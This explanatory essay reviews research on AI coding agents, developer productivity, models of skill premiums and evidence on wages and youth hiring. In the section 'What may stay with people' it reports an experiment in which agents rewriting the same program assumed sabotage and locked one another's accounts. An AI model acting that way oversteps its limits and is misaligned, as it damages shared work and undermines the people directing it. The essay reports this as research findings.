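In 2025, METR ran a randomized controlled trial with 16 experienced developers doing real tasks on projects they knew well. According to Tandem's *Intent Over Syntax*, the developers predicted that AI would make them about 24% faster. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

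METR's researchers blamed the time developers spent writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing code, Fortune (2025) reported. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code.

This is the best evidence here that AI caused a change in developers' speed, because the trial randomly assigned when they could use it. But the trial was small and included no novices, so it can't show whether less experienced people would have done better. It does suggest why experts might gain little. They already work quickly on projects they know thoroughly, and much of what they know isn't written down where the agent can read it. *Promises, Perils* also describes a separate study of 19 developers, in which the main obstacle to using an agent well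 was its lack of this unwritten knowledge.

The result is also old, since METR's developers used early-2025 tools and worked with the AI step by step instead of handing over whole tasks. Tandem reports, without figures, that a 2026 METR follow-up suggests the result has reversed as tools and working habits improved. The gains that Demirer and colleagues found are consistent with a reversal, but GitHub doesn't record working hours, so some of the additional commits could come from people working longer.

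Faster work can also create more work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects (those whose code anyone can read and reuse) sped up in the short term when they adopted Cursor, but their code became more complex in the long term. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) calls this technical debt, meaning future work created by shortcuts taken now. Sarkar found that reversals did not increase, but this is only partly reassuring, because code can be hard to change without being faulty enough to remove.

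Whether that debt builds up depends on who checks the agents' work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that coding agents wrote for 1,701 developers. The study ranked developers by how many of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and classed roughly the top fifth as "core" and the rest as "peripheral".

Core developers used agents mostly for documentation and tests. Peripheral developers used them about as often for bug fixes and new features as for documentation and tests, and some used agents far more than anybody else. The groups differed most clearly in how they checked the agents' work. Core developers more consistently waited for the project's automatic tests to pass before merging, while peripheral developers were more likely to merge without running any. Both groups accepted about three-quarters of the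 agents' pull requests unchanged.

These findings describe habits and don't measure gains. A core developer may choose documentation because a mistake there does little harm, or because nobody else wants to write it. "Core" also refers to a developer's position in one project, so a very experienced engineer who is new to a project counts as peripheral. Still, the pattern is consistent with experienced people bringing more to checking than to editing. If they also end up repairing what others merged without tests, part of a novice's gain in output would come from shifting work to the expert.

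### Working beyond one's own field

Agents may help people most with work they do not know how to do. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied this with programming languages. Because languages take time to learn, a developer who is fluent in one, such as Python, rarely writes professional software in another, such as Rust. An agent can write the Rust while the developer says what the program should do and checks that it does.

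Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 GitHub developers for 28 months and dated each person's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that listed Claude as a co-author. Before adoption, they worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, because in many months they published nothing. In the month of adoption, the average rose by 2.5. The increase shrank to 1.2 one month later and 0.7 two months later, then faded towards zero in the second half of the first year.

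Some of the jump comes from the method, because the commit that marks adoption often introduces a new language. When Quispe and Xu removed the languages in that first commit from each developer's record, the increase in the adoption month was still 1.6. When they counted only commits that did not list Claude as a co-author, it was 1.7.

Specialists took up the most new languages. Among the more active developers, those who had worked in few languages took up 0.98 new ones in the month of adoption, compared with 0.30 for those who had worked in many. Among the less active, the figures were 2.39 and 1.02. Specialists have more languages left to try, so Quispe and Xu's model predicts this pattern. They suggest that this kind of gain depends on how much unfamiliar work is within a person's reach rather than on the person's overall skill.

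That would not simply favor experts over novices, or the reverse. An accountant who knows one country's tax rules very well might use agents to prepare returns under another's. The accountant would gain customers, and colleagues who had earned a premium for knowing both systems would become less scarce. The accountant would still need to know enough to recognize a wrong return. Quispe and Xu claim only that the developers they studied can now produce work in more languages, not that they have learned them.

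They also treat their results as associations. A developer may install Claude Code because they have decided to start a project in Rust, in which case the project explains both the new tool and the new language. A test using a fake adoption date, a year before the real one, found no effect, which rules out some errors in the method but not this explanation.

Higher-paid people may be handing less of their work to agents. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 "skill files" from public GitHub projects. A skill file contains written instructions that teach an agent one job. They used a language model to measure how closely these instructions resemble the tasks of 748 American occupations.

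Among occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree or less, the resemblance increases with pay, but among those that require a master's degree or more, it decreases with pay. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. The best-paid work may be hard to specify in advance, or highly trained professionals may be able to decide how quickly their work is turned into written procedures. The first would protect experts for as long as agents need detailed instructions, while the second would protect them only until some of them, or a competitor, chose to write the instructions.

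The index describes occupations, not the people who wrote the files. Most contributors are technically advanced early adopters, so a programmer may well have written the file for a bookkeeping task. A high score for bookkeeping would then mean that someone has taught an agent to do bookkeeping, not that bookkeepers are directing agents.

### Agents outside software

Evidence from other kinds of work is thinner, and it is observational rather than randomized. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions at Perplexity, an AI search company, that began with nearly identical requests, some in its search product and some in its agent, Computer. The agent worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search.

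Yang and colleagues estimate that a task takes 36 minutes with the agent, compared with 269 minutes for a person using search, and costs 94% less. People who used the agent spent more of their follow-up messages on checking and extending the result. They also asked more often for work outside their occupation, much as Quispe and Xu's developers moved into new languages. But people chose which product to use, the company sells both, and its records would not include any checking users did elsewhere.

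*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) suggests that checking and correcting AI's work can take more time than the AI saves. It compared people and agents on 16 realistic tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Agents finished 88–97% faster than an average worker and at less than a tenth of the cost, but their work was worse and sometimes contained invented information. People who used AI for help within their usual way of working became 24% more efficient, while those who used it to automate the work became 18% slower, mainly because of the time they spent checking and correcting.

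Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so that slowdown has probably shrunk. The comparison still shows that an agent's speed is a poor guide to how much time it saves. Suppose an accountant takes 100 minutes to write a report and an agent takes 5. If the accountant then needs 113 minutes to find and fix the agent's errors, the job takes 118 minutes, 18% longer than without the agent. An accountant who can do the checking in 35 minutes saves 60. With the same agent, the time saved depends almost entirely on how well the person checks its work.

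None of these results are broken down by expertise, so they can't show whether experts do that checking faster than others. That would be the most useful thing to measure next, because checking faster would give experts an advantage when review is the bottleneck.

### Did autonomy shift the gains towards experts?

Demirer and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they applied the same method to a tool that only makes suggestions and to agents that do the work. They divided developers into four equal groups by how many commits each developer had made before adopting each tool. The table shows the increase in commits for each group.

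| Developers, by earlier activity | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

Agents raised output far more than autocomplete did, even for the most active developers, whose gain roughly tripled from 21% with autocomplete to 62% with agents. In the experiments with support workers, by contrast, the best people gained little or nothing from advice. But the least active developers still gained several times as much as the most active in percentage terms, and the gains favoured them most when agents worked alone.

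With agents that work alongside the developer, the most active quarter of developers went from about 21 commits a week to 34, and the least active quarter from 0.4 to 1.3. The ratio between them halved, from about 52 to 26, but the difference grew from 20 commits a week to 32.

Activity is also a poor measure of expertise. The data cover only public projects, so a senior engineer whose employer keeps its code private could fall into the least active quarter alongside a student. The result therefore doesn't contradict Sarkar's finding that more experienced developers accept more of an agent's code, which concerns different people and a different outcome.

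Practice seems to have mattered less than the quality of the model. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, the gain in commits stabilized, then rose sharply in November 2025, when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. If these developers had mainly been learning to direct the agent, the gain should have climbed steadily. The gain among autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the study, did not increase over time.

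These studies support Ide and Talamàs's argument that human time for the later stages limits what agents can deliver, which is where their model locates the reward for expertise. There is much less evidence for the other half of their argument, that the most expert people use that time better. Sarkar's gap in acceptance is about 6%, Anthropic's session records show little benefit from expertise beyond an intermediate level, and the only randomized trial found that experts lost time.

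The prediction may also assume a way of working that was not yet common. In the model, experts pull ahead by directing many agents at once, as when one accountant runs 20. Most of the developers in these studies adopted agents in 2025 and relied mostly on agents they watched at work. Even an expert who watches one agent at a time cannot multiply their expertise this way. The most active quarter added only 7% to their commits through agents that work alone, so few of them could have been running large teams of agents on their public projects.

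## Whether the skill stays scarce as agents improve

Every study of AI at work measures one generation of tools, and the next generation may change who gains. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) shows that a tool can narrow the gap between two workers while it is mediocre and widen it once it is excellent. In the paper's model, a worker's output depends on skill at each of the several tasks that make up a job. The worker hands a task to AI if the AI is better at it, and otherwise does it alone.

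### A gap that closes and then reopens

Suppose accounting consists of two equally important tasks. Execution covers matching entries and drafting schedules, and direction covers deciding what to do and whether the result is right. An accountant's output is the square root of the two skills multiplied together, so weakness in either task lowers total output. One accountant scores 4 at execution and 8 at direction, and the other scores 1 and 2. The table shows what happens when AI can execute but not direct.

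| AI's level at execution | Stronger accountant's output | Weaker accountant's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 2.00 | 3.66 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Until the AI reaches level 4, only the weaker accountant uses it, and the gap in their output closes. Above that level, both leave execution to the AI, and their output differs only because one directs it better. Each improvement in the AI then adds twice as much to the stronger accountant's output as to the weaker one's. Once the AI passes level 9, the gap is larger than it was before AI.

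Benzell and Myers measure inequality by this difference, so by their measure inequality falls and then rises. The ratio halves to 2 and stays there, because the stronger accountant is four times as good at direction and the square root of 4 is 2. Measured by the ratio, AI that takes over execution cannot leave the gap wider than before, as long as the better director was also the better executor.

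If the two skills are negatively correlated, the ratio can grow from the start. Suppose a senior partner has a skill of 1 at execution and 16 at direction, while a junior has 4 and 1. The partner produces 4 and the junior 2. AI that executes at level 4 raises the partner's output to 8 and does nothing for the junior, so the ratio doubles. This illustrates the first camp's argument, since the partner's judgment was always valuable but was limited by weak execution.

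The more productive worker could also be the one who executes faster. Suppose one accountant has an execution skill of 16 and a directing skill of 1, while a colleague has 1 and 4. They again produce 4 and 2 without AI. With AI at level 4, both produce 4. At level 16, the colleague produces 8 and the fast executor still produces 4. A survey that recorded only the ratio of higher to lower output would show 2 both before AI and at level 16, without showing that the two had changed places.

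The typical case depends on whether people who execute well also direct well, and nobody has measured that for agents. Benzell and Myers used the maths and verbal test scores of 1,618 Americans as a rough guide to how skills go together. The correlation was 0.61 overall, close to 0.8 in some lines of work and between 0.3 and 0.5 in others, such as legal services. No industry or occupation had a negative correlation. Benzell and Myers suggest that the positive correlation helps explain why seven of the ten experiments they list found narrower gaps. The AI in those experiments was typically better than the weakest workers but not the strongest, as in the upper rows of the table.

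Within one firm the pattern may differ, because firms tend to hire people of similar overall ability, so workers who are weaker at one task tend to be stronger at another. Suppose a firm employs three accountants who each produce 4. The first has a skill of 4 at both execution and direction, the second has 8 at execution and 2 at direction, and the third has 2 at execution and 8 at direction. AI that executes at level 16 raises their output to 8, 5.7 and 11.3 respectively. Benzell and Myers derive this result for firms that sort workers perfectly, and real firms sort less strictly. Still, agents could narrow gaps across an economy while creating new ones between colleagues on the same grade.

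The model holds jobs and the workforce fixed and leaves out prices. It also assumes that workers know when the AI is better than they are, which the struggling Kenyan business owners evidently did not. It does not include skill in using AI as a separate skill. Benzell and Myers say their predictions would become less clear-cut if workers who were better at using AI tended to be weaker in other skills.

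Benzell and Myers also consider an AI that executes at level 16 and learns to direct at level 4. The weaker accountant's output then rises from 5.66 to 8, and the ratio of the stronger accountant's output to the weaker's falls from 2 to 1.4. Once the AI directs at level 8, both accountants produce the same. They warn that full equality appears only because people in their model have no other task to differ in. But agent-operating skill can earn a large lasting reward only if agents remain worse than good operators at directing other agents.

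### How much of the directing agents can do

Agents have made the most progress at dividing up work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic's first such proof, published in September 2026, used dozens of agents. The newer models took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In that time, a person briefing 1,000 agents one at a time would have less than two minutes for each, so the agents and the software around them must have done most of the dividing.

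Proving a theorem is unusually easy to delegate because the theorem's statement is exact and a program rejects every wrong step. The person directing the agent therefore doesn't have to provide the specification or the checking, which are two of the four parts of agent-operating skill.

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested the management skills more directly. They gave ten models the job of orchestrator on 400 problems of eight kinds, such as searching the web for a table of facts or finding the cause of a computer failure. The orchestrator could not work on a problem itself, so it had to split the problem up, create other agents, choose a model for each and combine their results. Average scores ranged from 25 to 50 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 33 when directing other agents and 24 when working alone.

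The orchestrators were weakest at merging results into one answer. Running more agents at once did not reliably save more time, since badly organized agents wait for one another or repeat work. However, the orchestrator performed consistently better on several tasks when Gao and colleagues gave it lessons drawn from earlier runs. Other researchers train the skill into the model itself. *E³-Orch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach an orchestrator to set milestones, assign work and decide whether to start another round.

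Agents are less good at choosing between plausible plans. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 points at which an agent doing software or research work could have gone in two directions, one of which turned out better. They showed 14 models the work up to each point and asked which way to go. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

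The models scored 62% on average when the deciding fact was already visible and 21% when it would emerge only after much more work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference. But Pan and colleagues were able to improve this kind of judgment through training. A model trained by a teacher with access to the outcomes made better choices on new tasks and completed more of them.

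The benchmark has no score for people who chose before seeing the outcome, so it doesn't show that people keep an advantage in long-range judgment. Some of these choices may be unpredictable for anyone. If an accountant can trace a discrepancy by supplier or by date, and can learn which is quicker only by doing the tracing, an expert might guess as badly as the model does.

Agents also often continue an analysis when they should stop, as an accounting agent would if it reconciled a whole year from a wrong opening balance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on analyses with several stages, where the evidence sometimes shows that the next stage should not go ahead. The agents took the right route in 92% of cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of cases where they should have stopped. Even models that did well overall stopped in at most a quarter of the cases where they should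 have. The strict scoring is based on the computations an agent ran, not on what it decided, so some of these failures are skipped checks.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows both how far self-direction has come and where it fails. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and decided for themselves where to look. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Independent agents that researchers had assigned to particular parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the 266 flaws were outside those parts, and inside them the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. The self-directed agents therefore gained mainly from searching code that nobody had told them to search.

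In another experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. The games were poor, with baffling controls and a pace no person could follow. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one chief executive, changed little. Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in game design and "currently require significant human direction". Newer models did coordinate better. The older ones proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them. Later ones merged most of their changes but largely avoided working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, both shared files and merged its work.

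People still do most of the directing in ordinary use. Users of Claude Code made most of the planning decisions, and Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy while Claude executes it. But in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, forecasts that within a year or two, 90% of agent sessions will start with an agent that finds a problem on its own and messages someone with a fix. Cognition sells such an agent and Anthropic supplies the model, so both have reason to be optimistic. If the forecast is right, the user's part would shrink to accepting or rejecting the fix.

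### What may stay with people

Even agents that direct perfectly would need a person to set their goals. In a third experiment, Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging their work, for example by locking their accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, and in many of the successful runs the agents asked for a human to step in. More capable models did not always handle the conflict better, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. No model could work out which language was right, because the instructions conflicted and only a person could choose between them.

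Accountability may also stay with people. A client wants someone to answer for the accounts, and the accountant who signs them has to spend some time on each set, however good the agents are. That protects accountants' jobs, but anybody qualified can sign, just as anybody can have goals. Such tasks widen pay gaps among the people who do them only if some do them better or faster.

Checking is the human task at which people probably differ most. *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (Hidalgo-Pérez, 2026) models how this difference creates inequality within occupations. In the model, checking takes less work for people who know the field, but more as AI improves, because more sophisticated output needs a more knowledgeable reader. On a scale where senior workers start at 0.65 to 0.70 and juniors at 0.15 to 0.25, AI helps only those above about 0.54, because below that checking takes more than the AI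 adds. Over ten years in the model, experts' real wages rise by 13.5% and vulnerable workers' fall by 28.7%, which raises the ratio between them from 1.33 to 2.12.

These numbers depend on how the model treats progress. It multiplies the AI's benefit and the cost of checking by the same factor, so better AI increases the gains above the threshold and the losses below it but never moves anyone across it. If the cost of checking halved relative to the benefit, the threshold would be about 0.23 under the same formula, and some juniors would clear it. The Fermat proof is an extreme example of low checking costs, because a program checked it. Hidalgo-Pérez, by contrast, expects supervision costs to rise with the move from chat systems to agents.

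The threshold comes from the 2023 experiment with management consultants. The evidence on agents only partly fits it, because most novice sessions with Claude Code achieved at least part of the goal.

### When differences between managers fade

Some operators may need less time than others for the decisions that remain. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) uses managers of human teams to examine whether such differences last. Each subordinate takes up a fraction of the manager's day, and AI can shrink the routine part of that time, such as drafting briefs. Farach calls the rest the floor, which is the time needed for consequential decisions that nobody can easily try out first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story.

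The floor on the time each subordinate takes limits how many people a manager can lead. If that floor is 6% of the day, the limit is about 17 people, however good the AI. If the floor were zero, the number of people a manager could lead would grow without limit as AI improved.

Suppose two managers start by spending 30% of the day on each subordinate, and neither can cut that below 6%. One is twice as skilled, and AI saves that manager time much sooner. The table applies Farach's formula with the strongly skill-biased savings that some of the paper's simulations use. Pay rises more slowly than the number of subordinates, and a manager with twice as many earns about 1.6 times as much.

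| Amount of AI (index) | More skilled manager's span | Less skilled manager's span | Ratio of their pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 16.6 | 16.2 | 1.02 |

The more skilled manager pulls ahead at first and the other catches up later, because both approach the same limit. Farach shows that inequality among managers is purely temporary in this case. The result needs several conditions:

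- The set of managers stays fixed, with no hiring or promotion.
- Workers go to managers in proportion to the number each can lead, and every team is equally skilled on average.
- Managers keep a fixed share of what their teams produce.
- All managers have the same floor, and it is above zero.

The last condition is the least likely to hold. If the less skilled manager needed 12% of the day for each subordinate's hard decisions, that manager could oversee at most about 8 people, compared with about 17 for the more skilled manager, who would permanently earn 1.57 times as much. In one simulation with different floors, the Gini coefficient among managers rises from 0 to 0.28 and then falls towards 0.23. With no floor, and savings that favour the skilled, the coefficient keeps rising.

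The September 2026 version of Farach's paper corrects an earlier claim that inequality among managers grows faster with AI when the time savings favour skilled managers more strongly. That is not always true. Farach also wrote in the earlier version that adding a floor would leave the main conclusions qualitatively unchanged, but the floor determines how unequal managers' pay is in the long run.

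A temporary gap can still last a very long time. With the settings in the table and a wider range of skills, the least skilled manager gets within 1% of the limit only when the index of AI passes 3 million, while Farach's main simulation stops at 10. Farach also assumed the floors rather than measuring them, and notes that a model of people supervising people may not apply to people supervising AI agents.

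Farach's distinction still applies to operators. Handing routine work to agents quickly gives an early lead that others can close, while a lasting lead could come from being quick and right about the decisions that agents leave behind. The outstanding accountant in Ide and Talamàs's model has a similar advantage until agents can solve everything the accountant can. Farach treats the floor as permanent, but Pan and colleagues' finding that judgment can be trained suggests it might fall.

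### How fast the supply of operators can grow

A skill can lose its wage premium before machines take it over if enough people learn it. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI as a tool that only workers with AI expertise can use. In the model, AI progress increases the number of tasks where that expertise is useful, which widens wage gaps. When more workers have AI expertise, progress raises productivity more and inequality less.

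As a simplified example, suppose 10 of an industry's 100 accountants have the expertise, customers spend the same on every task, and the expertise is useful for a fifth of the tasks. The 10 share a fifth of the income and the other 90 share the rest, so an expert earns 2.25 times as much as another accountant. If better AI makes the expertise useful for two-fifths of the tasks, the ratio rises to 6. But if the number of experts also rises to 30, the ratio is about 1.6, lower than at the start.

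In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's second model, which concerns other skills, AI lets workers do tasks they previously lacked the skills for, and they move to whichever tasks pay best. Overall productivity then depends heavily on the tasks with few workers, which become bottlenecks, while wage inequality depends on how far workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. Better AI can therefore raise productivity and inequality together or move them in opposite directions. If agents let every accountant prepare foreign tax returns but few can review them, review becomes a bottleneck and reviewers earn more. Tools that helped more people review would raise output and reduce reviewers' pay advantage.

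Training could quickly increase the supply of operators if most of the benefit comes from reaching an intermediate level, as the Claude Code records suggest. Reaching that level doesn't take deep expertise, but it does take time. In Hidalgo-Pérez's model, workers with savings and secure jobs can spend up to half their time learning, while those without can spend 8%, so workers who start with almost the same expertise can end up far apart. These figures are assumptions, but unequal time to learn could create inequality among operators that has nothing to do with talent. An employer could remove this cause by paying for training during working hours.

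As agents become easier to use, more people can direct them well without training. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* quotes Anthropic's advice that "prompting gets simpler" with the newer model, and that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive. Anthropic recommends reviewing or removing those older instructions and giving the model criteria it can check its results against. Knowing how to spell out each step has therefore lost value within a year or so, but knowing what a correct result looks like is still as valuable as before.

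Rapid change in the tools helps newcomers by erasing the lead of people who mastered the previous version, but it also helps keep the skill scarce by preventing it from becoming standardized. The Lowell weavers' experience became worth paying for only after looms were standardized, and in Hassan and colleagues' model the college premium stays high as long as many of the tools in use are new. If a new AI model arrives every few months, people who adapt quickly could keep earning extra even though their knowledge of any one model doesn't stay scarce.

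## Whether gaps in output become gaps in pay

Researchers have begun to use payroll and tax records to find out whether the output gains from AI reach workers' pay.

### Why pay can stay the same when output rises

Competition can push fees down until clients get the whole gain, as it did for the accountant who closed three times as many books for less money. Or the employer may keep the gain. Suppose a firm pays an accountant $1,500 a week to complete 40 reconciliations, which it sells for $50 each, and agents raise the number to 60. If the accountant's pay and the price per reconciliation stay the same, the firm keeps the extra $1,000 a week, minus the cost of the agents.

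If the fee stays at $50, the firm and the accountant have an extra $1,000 a week to divide, and the split depends on what the accountant could earn elsewhere. If the 20 extra reconciliations come from the accountant's own skill, a rival could get them by hiring the accountant, so the employer has to match the rival's offer. If they come from agents that the firm has connected to its own records, the accountant would go back to 40 anywhere else, and the firm can keep the $1,000. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses this distinction, which comes from Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, to work out when AI should raise pay.

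Even a portable skill raises pay only if other employers are hiring. HR Brew blames slow American wage growth in 2026 partly on low hiring, because workers aren't finding new jobs that pay more. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute argues that policy has tilted bargaining power towards employers for decades, and that technology has little to do with slow wage growth. On that view, most American workers would gain little from agents, however well they directed them.

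Employers can also add tasks to a job without raising its pay. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. An accountant who finishes reconciliations early might also take on client emails, with the same title and salary. Some workers may accept this because the work has become easier or more interesting.

### What happened to the pay of Danish chatbot users

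Humlum and Vestergaard have the best evidence on individual pay, because they linked workers' answers about their AI use to records of their pay. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, software development, customer support and teaching. They used tax records to track the workers' monthly earnings and hours before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

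Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar people in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But chatbot users, like the German pencil users, were already better paid. Both groups of chatbot users were ahead by as much before ChatGPT existed. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay instead of levels, they found no premium and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% after two years.

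How informative this is about the link between output and pay depends on how much output rose. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported average time savings of 3%. The study would have detected a proportional rise in pay, but the data cannot exclude a 1.5% rise, which is what workers would have received if they had captured half of the gain.

Even workers who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day saw no rise in pay relative to non-users. They may have overestimated the savings, as METR's developers did. Rigid pay scales probably don't explain this, since the result was the same for software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate individually, as for teachers, whose pay follows collective agreements.

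The survey also asked about new work that AI had created, including reviewing its output, checking that it complied with the rules and fitting it into office routines. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on such tasks, compared with about 8% at workplaces that did not. These tasks resemble parts of directing agents, and the people who did them received no detectable extra pay.

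Chatbot users did change occupation more often than non-users, mainly into IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials. The survey found no such effect among accountants or teachers. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and about 3 of those points came from moving into better-paid occupations. This fits the second camp's prediction that AI lets people move into work they couldn't do before. But most of those other Danes had stayed in their occupations, and people often switch because the new job pays more. A comparison with non-users who also switched would show how much AI contributed.

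As with computers, AI could also have changed pay for users and non-users alike, and comparing the two groups would miss that. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations' share of Denmark's total hours and earnings had stayed stable at 20%. But their data end in December 2024, before most workers had used an agent.

### Whether AI is slowing American wage growth

In September 2026, news reports that AI was holding back American pay drew on *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* by Edlich and Slok (2026), who both work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks, weighted by importance, that people had been seen doing with Claude. Occupations with a share of at least half counted as highly exposed. They then used government wage data for 2015 to 2025 to compare average real pay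 in highly exposed and less exposed occupations before and after 2023. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between occupations and of changes that affect all of them in the same year.

Edlich and Slok estimate that pay in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, while employment did not change detectably. The figure compares average pay in 2023–25 with earlier years, so it isn't an annual rate of decline. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

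The estimate is fragile. Only 321 of roughly 800 occupations had usable data, and only 11 of those counted as highly exposed. When Edlich and Slok lowered the threshold for high exposure from 50% of tasks to 40%, the effect fell to 1.9%. When they raised it to 60%, the effect was 1.7% and could easily have been due to chance. They interpret these results as showing that stricter definitions capture harder-hit jobs, but the strictest definition gives the smallest effect.

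Taken literally, the figures imply that pay fell by roughly 15% in the four occupations between 50% and 60%, which are statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects. It seems more likely that the main calculation used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of dividing occupations into two groups. Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar work, which a comparison of two groups could not have produced because none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar. If the calculation did use the score, 6.7% is the predicted difference between a job that uses AI for no tasks and one that uses it for all of them, and the difference between the 11 occupations and the rest would be about 3%.

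Their own list of occupations is also hard to reconcile with a general squeeze. Real pay rose by 2% to 3% in four of the five most exposed occupations, including data entry and customer service, but fell by 6.1% among computer programmers.

Edlich and Slok also find that the effect is largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7%, and undetectable in the highest-paid quarter. That would widen pay gaps, contrary to the second camp's models. But this finding rests on the same calculations and even fewer occupations.

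Other economists have questioned the conclusion as well as the sample. According to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute says that AI may raise pay in less exposed jobs. If software becomes cheaper to write, companies can spend the savings on other staff. If programmers' pay stayed the same while everyone else's rose by 3%, the comparison would show programmers 3% behind, although nobody's pay had fallen. Zipperer also notes that technology companies hired too many people after the pandemic, and the correction would have slowed programmers' pay growth even without AI. Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay for any industry or group.

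An earlier study by the investment company Vanguard found the opposite of Apollo's result. The Donut's *AI is actually good for human careers, new research shows* (2025) reports that real wages rose by 3.8% in highly exposed occupations between mid-2023 and mid-2025, compared with 0.7% in others. Vanguard classified jobs by what AI could do in them, while Apollo used records of what people did with one company's model. Since these two reasonable measures give opposite results, the effect of AI on an average occupation's pay is probably still small compared with everything else that affects wages.

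National figures cannot settle whether gaps in output become gaps in pay. Workers received 52.9% of American business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since 1947, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), while productivity rose and real hourly pay fell. The third camp would expect this pattern, but it has other possible causes. Inflation was outpacing pay, and employers were hiring little. 凤凰网 adds that well-paid industries were cutting staff while restaurants and hospitals were recruiting, which lowers average pay even if nobody takes a pay cut.

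### Fewer jobs for young workers

Employers can also adjust by hiring fewer people, and American payrolls show a clearer change in hiring than in pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

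Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing.

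The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where people mostly work through tasks with Claude, employment was flat or rising, with small gains for workers over 40. This roughly matches the first camp's expectation that AI replaces routine junior work and supports experienced people.

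Base pay hardly moved. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both expert and inexpert tasks, with opposite effects on pay, or that employers may be slow to change salaries. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs. If firms reward their best agent operators through these payments, the rewards would not appear in the data.

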